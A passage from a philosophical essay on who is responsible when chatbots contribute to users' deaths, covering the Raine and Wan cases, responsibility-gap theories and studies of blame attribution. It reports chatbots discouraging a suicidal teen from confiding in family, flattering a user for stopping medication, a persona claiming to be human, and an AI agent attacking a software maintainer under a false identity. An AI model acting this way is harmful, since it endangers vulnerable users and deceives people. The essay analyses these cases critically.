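| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and can carry it out | A manager sincerely believes that users' well-being is not her job |

Matthias's argument concerns culpability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies and companies were already producing culpability gaps before learning machines existed, through the problem of many hands. They think AI makes these gaps worse because it involves more people and makes the result harder to predict.

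The fourth gap differs from the others because it arises before anyone is hurt. Some people do not realise that they have a duty, while others know their duty but lack the training or strength to resist pressure from above. OpenAI's admission that it had not focused on people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice suggests a failure of the first kind. Neither failure rules out blame for the harm that follows, since a manager may deserve blame for never having considered users' well-being.

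Da Silva doubts that it helps to give all four problems one name, because they have different causes and remedies. Suppose researchers could explain why a model produced a given sentence. The engineer could then answer the family's question, but there might still be nobody to blame.

### Could OpenAI have foreseen it?

The second step of the argument is true of individual sentences. Nobody at OpenAI could have predicted that on 27 March 2025 ChatGPT would advise Adam Raine not to open up to his mother. But the company did not need to predict that sentence to foresee that some users in crisis would get harmful replies. A food manufacturer that learns one tin in 10,000 contains dangerous bacteria cannot name the customers who will fall ill, but nobody would accept this as an excuse for selling the tins.

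Matthias dismisses this kind of knowledge in a footnote. He writes that even if 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance, that is no guarantee against errors, so it does not help settle who is responsible. He is right that there is no guarantee, but people can deserve blame for taking a risk even if they were not certain of the result.

With enough users, the result is nearly certain anyway. At OpenAI's rate of 0.15 per cent, about 1.8 million people in danger use ChatGPT each week. Suppose that only one in 10,000 of them gets a harmful reply. This rate is invented, but at that rate the company should expect 180 such users a week, and the chance of a week without any is

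(1 − 0.0001)^1,800,000 ≈ 10^−78.

Harm to a particular user also becomes easier to foresee as the messages accumulate. Suppose that each message about self-harm had a 1 per cent chance of getting a harmful reply. The Raines allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. For someone who sent that many, the chance of at least one harmful reply would be

1 − 0.99^377 ≈ 98 per cent.

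The calculation assumes that the replies are independent, which they are not, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Still, a company that says it could not have predicted a particular reply may have had strong reason to expect one like it.

OpenAI's rules already covered conversations about mental health, but its staff may not have known before Adam died how badly the safeguards could fail over many messages. If they didn't know, that would be a weak excuse unless they had a good reason for not testing long conversations, which is an ordinary thing to test in a product that people talk to for hours.

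The number of replies in Bowen Wan's case also matters because most of them left out the advice to talk to a doctor. One strange reply among hundreds could be a fluke, but the same omission in most of them is a tendency, which testers could find without knowing anything about Wan. They could have posed as a patient who wants to stop a prescribed drug and reports new symptoms over several weeks. Doctors have long known that seizures can return when a patient stops an epilepsy drug, so the danger was predictable, whether or not stopping the drug contributed to Wan's death.

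People are not to blame for a harm merely because they foresaw it. Engineers who open a motorway know that people will die on it, but they are not to blame if the road is useful and they have made it reasonably safe. For a chatbot, too, much depends on which precautions were available, how burdensome they would have been and how much good the product does. In another footnote, Matthias allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly disclosing their dangers. He calls that a different point and adds that there may have been no safe alternative, but for chatbots it is the main point. His examples of tasks that need learning machines are planetary exploration, traffic control and medical diagnosis. Conducting a romance with a 14-year-old is not a comparable task, and a company can easily offer a chatbot that doesn't do it.

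The argument is partly right, because no engineer is to blame for a sentence in the way that a friend who had written it to Adam would be. A company could also test long conversations, fix the faults it finds, respond to accumulating warning signs and tell users about the remaining risk, and a user could still die after a terrible reply. In that case nobody may deserve blame. On the public evidence, none of the five deaths is clearly of this kind. The Belgian man's comes closest, because Chai had no earlier death to learn from, but a company that sells companionship has reason to ask how its chatbot answers someone who is suicidal even before a death occurs.

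In an interview with The Irish Times (2023), Matthias said that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

### Is the gap an illusion?

Many philosophers deny that responsibility gaps exist. Peter Königs calls them a "philosophical mirage", according to Da Silva's survey. He argues that AI systems do not really act independently of the people who develop and use them, and that the harm they cause results from somebody's recklessness or malice. This fits the Raines' allegations well. If Sam Altman cut safety testing short while knowing the danger, his recklessness explains why he is to blame, without any theory of learning machines.

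Königs's account is less helpful when a company has been careful, because there is no recklessness or malice to find. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss an answer by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who compare AI to a bridge. Bridges occasionally collapse without anyone being culpable, and people accept this if the engineers took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would accept the same for AI if its makers had reduced the risk as far as the technology allowed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this assumes people can set standards of reasonable care for AI as they have for bridges, which is the point in dispute. The objection matters for chatbots because, until there is an agreed standard for testing long conversations, a company can call almost any death an accident while its critics call it negligence.

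Johannes Himmelreich gives three conditions for a responsibility gap: a "merely minimal agent" did something, nobody is responsible for it, and a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. Such an agent can pursue goals and act on its own but cannot respond to moral reasons. If ChatGPT counts as one, Adam's case meets the first condition, and the comparison with a friend shows that it meets the third. Himmelreich is among those who think the second condition normally fails, because a proper description of the case reveals people who had enough control to be responsible.

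In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) reject Himmelreich's third condition. They think it is a mistake to judge a machine by how much blame an adult would deserve, because a machine is more like a young child, who deserves none. This comparison still leaves the company open to blame. If a six-year-old gave terrible advice on a crisis line, people would blame whoever let her answer the phone rather than the child.

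Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call a similar idea indirect blame. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but he is to blame for the crash because he could have decided earlier not to drive. The person with the earlier control can also be someone else, as when a saboteur damages a car that another person then crashes. Likewise, OpenAI's staff could not intervene in any single reply, but they could decide months earlier how to test the model and what should happen to a heavily flagged account. This is the best answer to Matthias's second step, because it accepts that nobody controlled the output and shows why somebody may still be to blame.

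They also have a more ambitious argument, which is meant to show that the very idea of a gap is incoherent:

1. In a responsibility gap, blame is fitting but nobody can be blamed.
2. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to assign it to someone.
3. There can be a reason to do something only if it is possible to do it.
4. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to assign it, and the gap cannot exist.

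The argument succeeds against this definition but not against Da Silva's. His definition requires people to feel strongly that someone should be responsible, and they can feel this even when they cannot be satisfied. If Adam's parents are certain that someone at OpenAI deserves blame, and an honest investigation finds nobody who does, there is a painful mismatch whether or not blame was ever fitting. The argument implies only that either the parents or the investigators are mistaken.

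Oimann and Tollon suggest that the dispute has lasted because the two sides start from different ideas of responsibility. On one view, people are responsible if they had the right kind of control and knowledge, regardless of how anyone feels about them. On the other, which goes back to the philosopher P.F. Strawson, people are responsible if it is fitting for others to respond to them with attitudes such as resentment or gratitude. Oimann and Tollon found nobody who held the second view and also believed in responsibility gaps. Even on the second view, though, resentment can be unjustified, as when a crowd resents a small child. Whether a family's anger at a chatbot company is fitting depends largely on how careful the company was.

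### Is it really a problem about AI?

Joan Llorca Albareda thinks the gap is an older problem in a new form. *Uncovering the Gap* (2024) considers three views of what an AI system is. If it is a moral agent that can bear responsibility, we should understand it as we understand a responsible group, such as a company. If it is a moral agent that cannot bear responsibility, or is not a moral agent at all, only humans can be held responsible, and the difficulty is the problem of many hands.

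This is a fair description of Adam's case, where the main obstacle is that outsiders don't know who at OpenAI made which decision. But the reduction is not complete. A hobbyist could write all the training text, train a small chatbot and put it online without anyone's help, and she still couldn't predict what it would write. Unpredictability is therefore a separate problem from the number of people involved, though in her case it is manageable. If she tested the chatbot carefully and limited what people could use it for, a harmful reply may be an accident, but if she neglected these precautions, she is to blame. Llorca Albareda does accept that AI adds something new, including new things to be responsible for, such as the choice of data and the criteria used in training.

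Veluwenkamp and Hindriks propose looking for missing control instead of missing blame. They define a control gap as a shortfall between the control an agent has and the moral control it should have, or at least imitate. Such a gap exposes other people to an unacceptable risk, and whoever builds, deploys or regulates the system has a duty to close it. They suggest doing so through, for example, safer engineering or giving people meaningful control over what the system does. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) would replace the term "responsibility gap" with two new ones. An "epistemic" gap exists when it is hard to identify who is to blame, and a "control misalignment" exists when control is in the wrong place.

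If the Raines' allegations are true, the second term describes their son's last months well, because OpenAI's software flagged messages but had no instruction to act on them, and the employees who could have acted did not know about them. This description has an advantage over the search for a culprit, because engineers can correct a misalignment before anyone is hurt. But someone who neglects a duty to close a control gap can still deserve blame. The definition also depends on how much control a chatbot company should have, which is another form of the dispute about reasonable care.

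John Danaher thinks some responsibility gaps are welcome. As Da Silva explains, Danaher has in mind tragic choices, in which even the right decision does serious harm. People can deny that a choice is tragic, bear the burden of making it themselves, or delegate it to a machine. Delegation sometimes has advantages, since a machine does not suffer over its decisions. Danaher is willing to accept that nobody will then be responsible for the harm.

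A chatbot company could face such a choice. If it has one reviewer and two users in apparent danger, software might decide whose messages she reads first. But the replies in the five cases were not the lesser of two evils. For example, advising Adam against confiding in his mother was not necessary to prevent a worse harm. And even when a company delegates a tragic choice to software, people choose the rule the software applies, so they can at least explain that rule to those it harms.

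The disagreement leaves a rather small gap, consisting of deaths to which a harmful reply contributed even though the company took all reasonable care. Nyholm and Lang, who write about medical AI whose workings are opaque even to its users, think that people should fill such gaps by voluntarily taking some responsibility for things that are not strictly their fault. One difficulty, which Da Silva mentions, is that people can choose to pay or to explain, but perhaps not to deserve blame. For example, a new chief executive who apologises for a predecessor's product may sound sincere despite having done nothing to apologise for.

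### The lorry driver

Daniel Tigard suggests that people find responsibility gaps partly because they think only about blame. Even if nobody deserves blame, we may still be able to ask someone for their reasons. Maximilian Kiener goes much further and argues that harm from AI usually leaves too many responsible people. In *AI and Responsibility*, he focuses on answerability and borrows his main example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver runs over a child through sheer bad luck.

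Nobody blames the driver, but he would be treating the child's family with contempt if he shrugged and called the death bad luck that had nothing to do with him. Kiener explains this with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that when people fail to do what they had reason to do, that reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing. For example, a father who cannot take his children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The driver had an obligation to keep pedestrians safe. Because the child died, he now owes the family an answer that acknowledges his part, explains what happened and assures them that he took care.

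Kiener concludes that a person is answerable for a harm if two conditions hold:

1. The person caused the harm or contributed to it.
2. The person had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

Neither condition requires that anyone was at fault or foresaw the particular accident, so a language model's unpredictability is no defence. If ChatGPT's replies contributed to Adam's death, the engineers who fine-tuned the model, the product managers who chose its default settings and the executives who approved the launch all meet both conditions. People who wrote the forum posts in its training data contributed too, but they had no obligation to guard against how a chatbot might use their words. An engineer at a rival company is not answerable either, even if her chatbot would have given the same replies, because Adam was not using it.

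Making only a small contribution to a death does not excuse anybody. If two gunmen each fire a bullet and it takes both bullets to kill the victim, each gunman must answer for the whole death, because a death cannot be divided. According to Kiener, the size of a person's contribution can affect how strong their obligation to answer is and whom the family should approach first, but not whether the person is answerable.

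This abundance creates a dilemma. A family cannot question everyone who worked on a chatbot, and Kiener thinks singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. He proposes that somebody can step forward and take responsibility, which allows the others affected to hold that person answerable without injustice. The dilemma seems less severe than he suggests. By his own account, it may be appropriate to question people with more responsibility first, so it is not arbitrary for the Raines to begin with whoever set the launch date or decided what to do about flagged accounts. If someone volunteers, the search for the people who made the mistakes may also end early, as Thompson warned.

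The most serious objection to Kiener is that owing an answer is much less than deserving blame. The lorry driver owes the family an answer although he did nothing wrong. If the same is true of everybody at OpenAI, Kiener has not found anyone who deserves blame for Adam's death, so he has not closed the gap that Matthias described. Matthias did say that being responsible can mean being able to explain one's intentions and beliefs. Kiener answers that part of his worry, but not the part about resentment and censure.

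Kiener replies that there is a gap only if something necessary is missing. He argues that a fair system of answerability would show respect for victims and encourage people to take care, leaving little need for blame, and that anyone who claims there is a gap must explain what blame would add. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people who can expect to escape blame have less incentive to prevent harm, and that blaming someone reinforces a community's commitment to its norms.

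An example suggests that they are right about cases of real wrongdoing. Suppose a manager tells a bereaved family, truthfully and in detail, that she knew the chatbot was unsafe and released it because she wanted her bonus. She has answered every question, but the family would not think the matter was closed. Kiener can agree, because he accepts that blame may be warranted when the answers reveal fault. On this reading, answerability is how people find out whether anybody deserves blame, and it cannot replace blame when somebody does. If the answers show that everyone took proper care, an honest account may be all the family can fairly demand.

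Kiener's first condition is a problem in practice because a company can dispute that its chatbot contributed to a death at all. But he presents his two conditions as sufficient for being answerable, not as necessary. The Raines can reasonably ask OpenAI for an account before anyone has settled what caused their son's death, because they need that account to find out.

### Could the chatbot itself be responsible?

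All of this assumes that the chatbot cannot deserve blame. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) defends that assumption by looking at how language models work. Keshet argues that only an agent that can commit itself to something can be morally responsible. Such an agent must have thoughts that mean something to it and be able to regard its actions as its own. On this account, language models meet neither condition, so they are not responsible for what they produce.

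Keshet illustrates the first requirement with a thermometer. Its display is about the temperature only because people read it that way, and when the display is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, not made a mistake. A person who thinks there is a dog in the yard can be mistaken, because the thought means something to her. For the second requirement, Keshet contrasts someone who deliberately deceives a friend with someone who hurts a bystander during an epileptic seizure. Only the deceiver can justify or take back what he did.

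The title refers to the last step in producing each piece of a reply. The model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software then usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose that only two continuations are possible, a kind one with a probability of 90 per cent and a cruel one with 10. Engineers can adjust the odds with a setting called temperature, T. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If T is 0.5, the chance of the cruel continuation falls to

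0.1² ÷ (0.9² + 0.1²) ≈ 1.2 per cent.

If T is 2, the chance of the cruel continuation rises to 25 per cent. The software can also be set to always take the likelier continuation, and then the cruel one never appears. Nobody would think that the lower setting had made the model more conscientious. Keshet is right that a random draw does not make anyone the author of the result, even if the variety of the model's replies can look like free choice. The example also shows that the engineers have a lot of control over replies that none of them can predict.

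The rest of his argument is weaker. He writes that sampling plays no part in training, which is wrong for chatbots such as ChatGPT, because companies also train them by scoring replies that the models have generated. A cell-by-cell description of a brain would not mention commitments either. Keshet allows that genuine thoughts may be physical processes, so he needs a further reason why a neural network could not have them. He points out that a model can defend promise-keeping in one conversation and promise-breaking in the next without regarding either view as binding. People are inconsistent too, but they can feel obliged to resolve the inconsistency, and there is little sign that chatbots have a similar sense of obligation.

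Companies would gain little if Keshet turned out to be wrong. A clinic that hires a dangerous counsellor without checking his record is to blame for hiring him, however much blame he deserves himself. ChatGPT also has no money to compensate the Raines.

In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Guido Löhr thinks that conversation creates its own kind of responsibility gap. He starts from the fact that people do things by speaking. Someone who makes a statement owes the listener the truth, and someone who makes a promise owes it to a particular person to keep it. Unlike the duty not to run people over, these obligations are personal. Users treat chatbots as making statements and promises, and Löhr thinks we have no other vocabulary for what chatbots do. But if a chatbot breaks a promise, there seems to be nobody who owed it to the user to keep it.

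For orders and contracts, Löhr accepts the usual answer that a chatbot speaks for its owner, as a sales assistant does. If someone buys chocolate through Amazon's assistant Alexa and receives socks, Amazon owes the apology. He thinks this answer fails for a future, more personal Alexa that learns from its user. If that Alexa agrees to turn the oven on at six and the user comes home to cold food, Amazon can reply that the device is not defective and still has to learn. So either chatbots do not really speak, or, as Löhr prefers, people must broaden their idea of responsibility to include them.

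Keshet's argument leads to the first. He would say no promise exists, because a promise needs someone committed to keeping it. Both philosophers agree that a chatbot cannot be responsible in the ordinary sense, but they disagree about whether to change the concept. Changing it would do little for the families. It would let them say that ChatGPT owes them an apology, but ChatGPT could produce one immediately, without any burden on itself or anyone at OpenAI.

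Löhr's excuse for Amazon also depends on the stakes being low. A user can put up with a few cold dinners while a device learns his habits, but no company may treat a suicidal boy as part of a learning process. Löhr says that a company is responsible when its chatbot makes racist remarks, partly because it can correct the problem. By the same reasoning, OpenAI is responsible for replies that discourage people from seeking help, and Meta is responsible for a persona that told Thongbue Wongbandue it was a real woman.

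Löhr is right, though, that something is missing from these conversations. Eliza reportedly told the Belgian man that they would live together in paradise. Chai's staff never made him that promise, and if Keshet is right, Eliza could not make one. The man seems to have relied on a promise that nobody had given him, so it would be pointless to look for someone who broke it. But it still makes sense to ask Chai's staff why they offered a lonely and frightened man a product that talked as if it were a person.

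## Do companies make responsibility hard to assign?

It can be hard to tell who was responsible for a chatbot's reply because of how language models work, but also because of the company's choices about how to divide work, what to test and what to record. If the company could easily have made it clear who was responsible, it is partly to blame for the confusion, even if it never intended any.

Some organisations benefit from confusion about who is responsible. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe et al., 2026) cites research arguing that organisations exploit this confusion by presenting AI as objective and independent of human influence. But a company can also make responsibility unclear through haste or habit, and outsiders can rarely tell whether it did so deliberately.

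### Whose job is it?

*Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) draws on interviews with 27 people who work on AI. They came from eight companies, ranging from small start-ups to multinationals with more than 100,000 staff, and from three universities and six open-source projects. They lived in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa, and all but one were men.

The developers readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but they nearly always thought that preventing it was someone else's job, usually someone outside their own team. One, who worked on general-purpose tools, compared himself to a man who makes pipe-making machines and cannot stop a customer from turning the pipe into gun barrels. Another, who had built a translation system from existing parts, did not take full responsibility for the parts because other people had written them. He also did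 not take full responsibility for biased translations, because he thought the final responsibility lay with the client who put the system into service.

A third participant led the technical work on virtual-reality software for the defence industry. He knew that someone could alter it to encourage users to kill themselves, but took some comfort in how difficult that would be. He said that because programme managers dealt with the customers, he could "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects". Each of these views sounds reasonable alone, but if everyone in the chain holds one, nobody checks what the finished product does to people.

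The harms that engineers treated as their job were mainly privacy violations and some narrow forms of bias. Laws and well-known scandals had made them aware of these, and a team could handle them as a separate task without slowing other teams down. Engineers often left other ethical work undone or passed it to contractors and lower-status staff. One participant had no time for it in his normal week, and nobody above him had told him to worry about it. Harm that a chatbot does to a lonely user over several months would easily be overlooked this way, because no single team can check for it by inspecting its own part of the system.

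In *Responsible AI Practices*, Ruster lists four common barriers to responsible AI: this way of dividing work, the belief that technology is neutral, a lack of power to act, and the culture of the organisation.

Some of the engineers did act on their doubts. One watched videos of garment workers whose employer wanted software to track their movements from six in the morning until nine at night. She realised the software would count their breaks as doing nothing, and her team kept postponing the project until the client gave up. She was perhaps the only person on the team who had watched the videos. Vallor and Vierkant explain that people often act without full knowledge or control in ordinary life too, and learn to be responsible by having to answer to those they can hurt. When programme managers keep customers away from engineers, the engineers lose contact with the people who could teach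 them this.

The interviews took place before ChatGPT came out, and many of the participants were several steps removed from the people who would use their work. OpenAI trains its own model and sells it directly to the public, so it cannot blame a client in the same way. The findings apply better to a small company that rents a model and writes a romantic character for it. If a user dies, the model's developer can blame the character, and the small company can say it never saw the training data.

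A business that says it did not know the dangers of an AI system it uses may be telling the truth. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why. The suppliers may keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial reasons. They may not realise that they have created a danger. Or the danger may appear only when the parts start working together. Only the suppliers' silence is plainly a choice, though a buyer who launches a companion chatbot without asking about suicide has made a choice as well. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute compares AI companies to Nike, which at first denied responsibility for sweatshop conditions because a subcontractor employed the workers who made its shoes. But Nike had chosen the subcontractor and could have asked to see the factory.

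### Missing tests, missing names and secret files

A company can also fail to learn about a risk because it doesn't measure it. OpenAI launched its April 2025 update without a test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the danger. Nothing suggests that anybody left out the test to stay ignorant. Still, excusing companies for risks they had not measured would give them a reason to test as little as possible.

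An experiment suggests that people do not excuse developers for failing to test their systems. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), 159 people in Britain and the United States judged a story in which an AI system hacks into bank accounts. In one version, the developer's tests had shown that the system could attack banks, but it released the system anyway to beat competitors. In the other, the developer had never run the tests. Participants blamed the developer about equally in both. However, the user ordered the hacking in the first version and had only asked for money in the second, so the user's guilt may have reduced the blame on the developer in the first. Knowingly releasing a dangerous product is normally worse than failing to check it, but the difference is smaller if the developer had good reason to check.

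OpenAI wrote "we decided" in its public account without naming anyone, but it may well have a complete internal record of who approved that update. When several companies are involved, the records themselves are often poor. According to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), few standards exist for keeping records along the chain of companies behind an AI product. This makes it hard to trace where something went wrong, and each company can plausibly blame another.

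While a record is kept secret, responsibility is as hard to assign as if the record didn't exist. Elish (2019) recounts in *Moral Crumple Zones* that after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, the plant's management and the regulator hid the extent of the damage from the public for days and weeks. Meanwhile, their press releases helped direct newspapers' attention to the operators' mistakes.

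Secrecy about chatbot deaths is sometimes justified. OpenAI gave the court Adam Raine's transcripts under seal, and they contain the private thoughts of a boy who can no longer object to their publication. But his privacy is no reason to withhold the minutes of a launch meeting. A company can have a commercial reason to hide how it trained a model, but it is hard to see what a competitor would gain from learning which manager approved the model.

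### Blaming the chatbot

Companies can also make responsibility harder to assign by treating the chatbot as a speaker in its own right. In 2022 Air Canada's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. The airline refused to pay and argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. A tribunal in British Columbia said this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected the argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay.

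Few companies go that far, but a product's design can suggest something similar. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* that conversation is only one possible form for AI and that companies chose it. People tend to treat a chatbot's replies as coming from a competent speaker with intentions, even when they know the system is automated. Joseph Weizenbaum noticed this in the 1960s with ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist. When a chatbot calls itself "I" and apologises for its mistakes, users can more easily forget that a company built it to do so.

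Some philosophers have assumed that people would find it absurd to hold a machine morally responsible. Kneer and Christen (2024) tested this in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* with 103 people in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany. Participants read about a general who sends an aircraft to attack a factory, and a pilot who bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. For some, the pilot was an experienced human, and for others, an AI system capable of making its own decisions. Participants rated how morally responsible the pilot and the general were, from 1 to 7.

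The AI pilot's average rating was above the middle of the scale, though clearly lower than the human pilot's. The general's rating was 0.58 to 0.73 standard deviations higher when he had sent the AI, depending on the country, but it was still lower than a human pilot's. The average for pilot and general together was about the same in both versions, but in the AI version people gave much of the blame to something that cannot be held accountable. Kneer and Christen warn that people with dubious motives could exploit this to escape blame.

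Carro and Lagnado's participants also blamed the AI readily, especially when it had chosen the crime itself. When the user had only asked for money and the AI decided to hack the banks, 50 people rated the AI's blame at an average of 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. In a second experiment, where the user ordered the hacking, the averages were 47 for the AI and 87 for the user. A company that describes its model as making decisions may therefore encourage people to blame the model.

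The results are more mixed when people judge ordinary chatbots. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 mostly young people 11 conversations, each with a manipulative reply and a neutral one, and asked who was responsible for the manipulation. When a chatbot posed as a licensed mental health counsellor, 22 blamed the company, eight the model, two the user and two nobody. When a chatbot supplied a list of academic references that looked invented, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and two the user. People seem to blame the company when they suspect deliberate design and the model when they suspect a malfunction. One participant thought that a disclaimer saying the chatbot may be wrong put the company in a "grey area", although the company still built the chatbot.

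Flattery was harder to judge. Half of the participants failed to recognise an excessively flattering reply as manipulative, and six held the user responsible, in one case for trusting the chatbot blindly. Another conversation resembled Bowen Wan's, because the chatbot praised a user for stopping a medicine. One participant found the praise heart-warming and felt deceived only after reading the safer reply, whereas Wan had no second reply for comparison.

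### Where does the chatbot's share go?

Courts cannot make a chatbot pay, so a juror who blames it must move that blame elsewhere. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined where people move it. The researchers asked 199 Americans to divide fault in two of four invented cases, which involved a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data. Of the 190 people whose answers passed a check, 69 gave the AI system some fault. The researchers then told the participants that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

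Three participants had divided the fault for the leaked manuscript in exactly the same way, but they moved the AI's 15 per cent differently:

| | Victim | Company offering the AI | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One participant, afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another, afterwards | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| The last, afterwards | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

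One participant assigned the AI's whole share of responsibility to the company. Another raised everyone's share in proportion. The last reduced the company's share and more than doubled the victim's.

In 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI, at least some of its share of the blame went to the victim or the user. That count is generous because it includes people who merely kept everyone's shares in proportion. Without them, it is 26 of 95 judgements. In these stories, the user gave the AI instructions and the victim was someone else. When a chatbot's user dies, the user and the victim are the same person, so blame moved to either falls on the person who died. Jurors might also be more reluctant to blame someone who has died than a careless author who has lost a manuscript.

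There seems to be no experiment yet in which people judge who is responsible for a chatbot user's death. Carro and Lagnado open their paper with the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, but all the stories they gave participants are about bank hacking. When they added the developer's conduct to the story in which the user had only asked for money, participants judged the user significantly less harshly, while their view of the AI hardly changed. If this holds for chatbot deaths, people will blame the user more when a company hides its decisions.

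### The person nearest the accident

Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Similarly, when an automated system fails, a person who had only limited control over it takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the self-driving Uber car that killed a woman crossing a road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. A safety driver sat at the wheel to watch the system and take over in an emergency. Uber's software had not recognised the woman as a pedestrian. The car was a Volvo whose own safety features would probably have braked in time, but they were disabled whenever Uber's software was driving. Within days, the local police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. The driver later pleaded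 guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors never charged Uber.

The driver bore some blame because she had been looking down, and the police thought she had been streaming a television show. But Elish argues that other people had given the driver a job that humans do badly. Decades of research on pilots show that people who monitor a reliable machine become less alert, lose their skills and struggle to take over quickly. The people who designed the job and disabled the brakes had more control over the danger than the driver did, and more time to think about it.

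A chatbot's user is like the safety driver in some ways. Companies warn that replies may contain mistakes and leave users to catch them. Users are least able to do this when they most need to. Wan was having trouble with her memory and speech when she needed to notice that ChatGPT was misreading her symptoms. Adam was 16 and could not know that the model's safeguards might weaken as the conversation got longer. When OpenAI answers his parents by saying that he misused the product, it treats him like an operator who failed to follow the manual.

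The comparison between the chatbot user and Uber's driver fails in other ways. Uber paid its driver to supervise the car, but nobody hires a user to supervise a chatbot, so a user has less of a duty to catch its mistakes. The driver also took the blame for someone else's death, while the user is the person who died.

The public has not simply blamed the users in the best-known cases either. Elish's own counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, may help explain this. By the time the public heard about the overdoses, months of inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the machine's operators had almost no way of knowing it had malfunctioned. Similarly, the Raines found their son's conversations before the public had heard of him. If nobody finds the logs, other people see only a suicide and have no reason to ask what a company did.

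Employees can become crumple zones too. Suppose that a company's software flags 13.6 million users a week, the number that the imaginary filter in an earlier calculation produced, and that the company hires 1,000 people to review them. Each reviewer has 13,600 users to judge in a 40-hour week, which leaves

144,000 seconds ÷ 13,600 ≈ 11 seconds

for each. If a user dies after a reviewer has dismissed the warning, the records will show her name and her mistake. They may not show who decided that 1,000 reviewers were enough.

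### Is it always the company's choice?

Companies have good reasons to divide work. Nobody could build ChatGPT if every engineer had to understand all of it, and the people who know most about suicide rarely know how to train a model. Widder and Nafus, who criticise the habit of thinking in separate parts, also cite research suggesting that software built in separate parts may need fewer repairs and be easier to fix. The evidence is mixed, since mistakes can occur where the parts meet.

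Part of the opacity is also technical. Even a chatbot's makers cannot fully explain its replies, as Ghosh and colleagues note, so better meeting minutes would not have told the Raines why ChatGPT produced the sentence about their son's mother. Keeping records can also discourage candor. Hospitals and airlines often let staff report mistakes in confidence because people who expect blame tend to keep quiet. An engineer might not write down her doubts about a launch if she knows that a lawyer may one day read them.

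*No One to Blame* takes this view furthest. Drawing on 15 papers and interviews with 27 experts, it argues that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability impossible. Its main example is OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. A volunteer maintaining another software project rejected a change proposed by an OpenClaw agent, and the agent attacked him. The agent used an invented human identity, and nobody could identify the person running it.

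Yet the argument covers only what people can achieve under the existing arrangement. It doesn't rule out that a different arrangement may make accountability possible, and here a small change might have been enough. If the project had accepted contributions only from accounts with a verified owner, there would have been a person to ask.

This suggests testing whether a chatbot company could easily have changed its records or roles before the death to make clear who was responsible. If so, the company chose the confusion or at least tolerated it. If not, the difficulty probably comes from the technology or the work itself.

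| What outsiders cannot tell | Cheap change | Would it have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved OpenAI's April 2025 update, and what they knew about the testers' doubts | A signed launch note that lists the doubts | Yes, if outsiders could see it |
| Who decided what should happen after hundreds of flags on one account | One manager in charge of that decision | Yes |
| Who had to act when the user of a rented model mentioned suicide | A clause in the contract between the two companies | Yes, for future disputes between them |
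| Why ChatGPT produced one particular sentence | None known | No |

OpenAI may already have the first two in its files, in which case the obstacle is secrecy and the change is cheaper still.

The test is open to hindsight, since any record seems easy to have kept once we know which one we need. It is fair only if a sensible person could have seen the need in advance. Records of launch approvals easily meet that condition, because after any fatal accident people ask who declared the product safe. It would be less fair to expect a company to have recorded why a rater preferred one friendly reply to another. Passing the test also doesn't make anyone guilty, since the person who signed the launch note may have had good reasons, and a note may be missing because someone was busy.

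That excuse gets weaker with time. OpenAI learned from the Raines' lawsuit in August 2025 what a bereaved family wants to know, including who approved the model and who was supposed to act on the warnings. Wan died more than five months later. If OpenAI cannot tell her parents who was in charge of how ChatGPT answers people who want to stop taking a prescribed drug, it can hardly say that nobody had raised the question.

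## How is responsibility divided between the company, the user and the family?

Even a company with perfect records could argue that the user was responsible for their own death, or that people close to the user should have prevented it. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), by Voinea, Register and colleagues, considers the user's part by comparing chatbots with novels and video games. Its title refers to Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, whose hero takes his own life. After the novel came out in 1774, there were reports of suicides among young men, apparently because some readers identified with Werther. Goethe could do little about this, and a chatbot company might hope to be judged as leniently as he was.

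### Is a chatbot like a novel?

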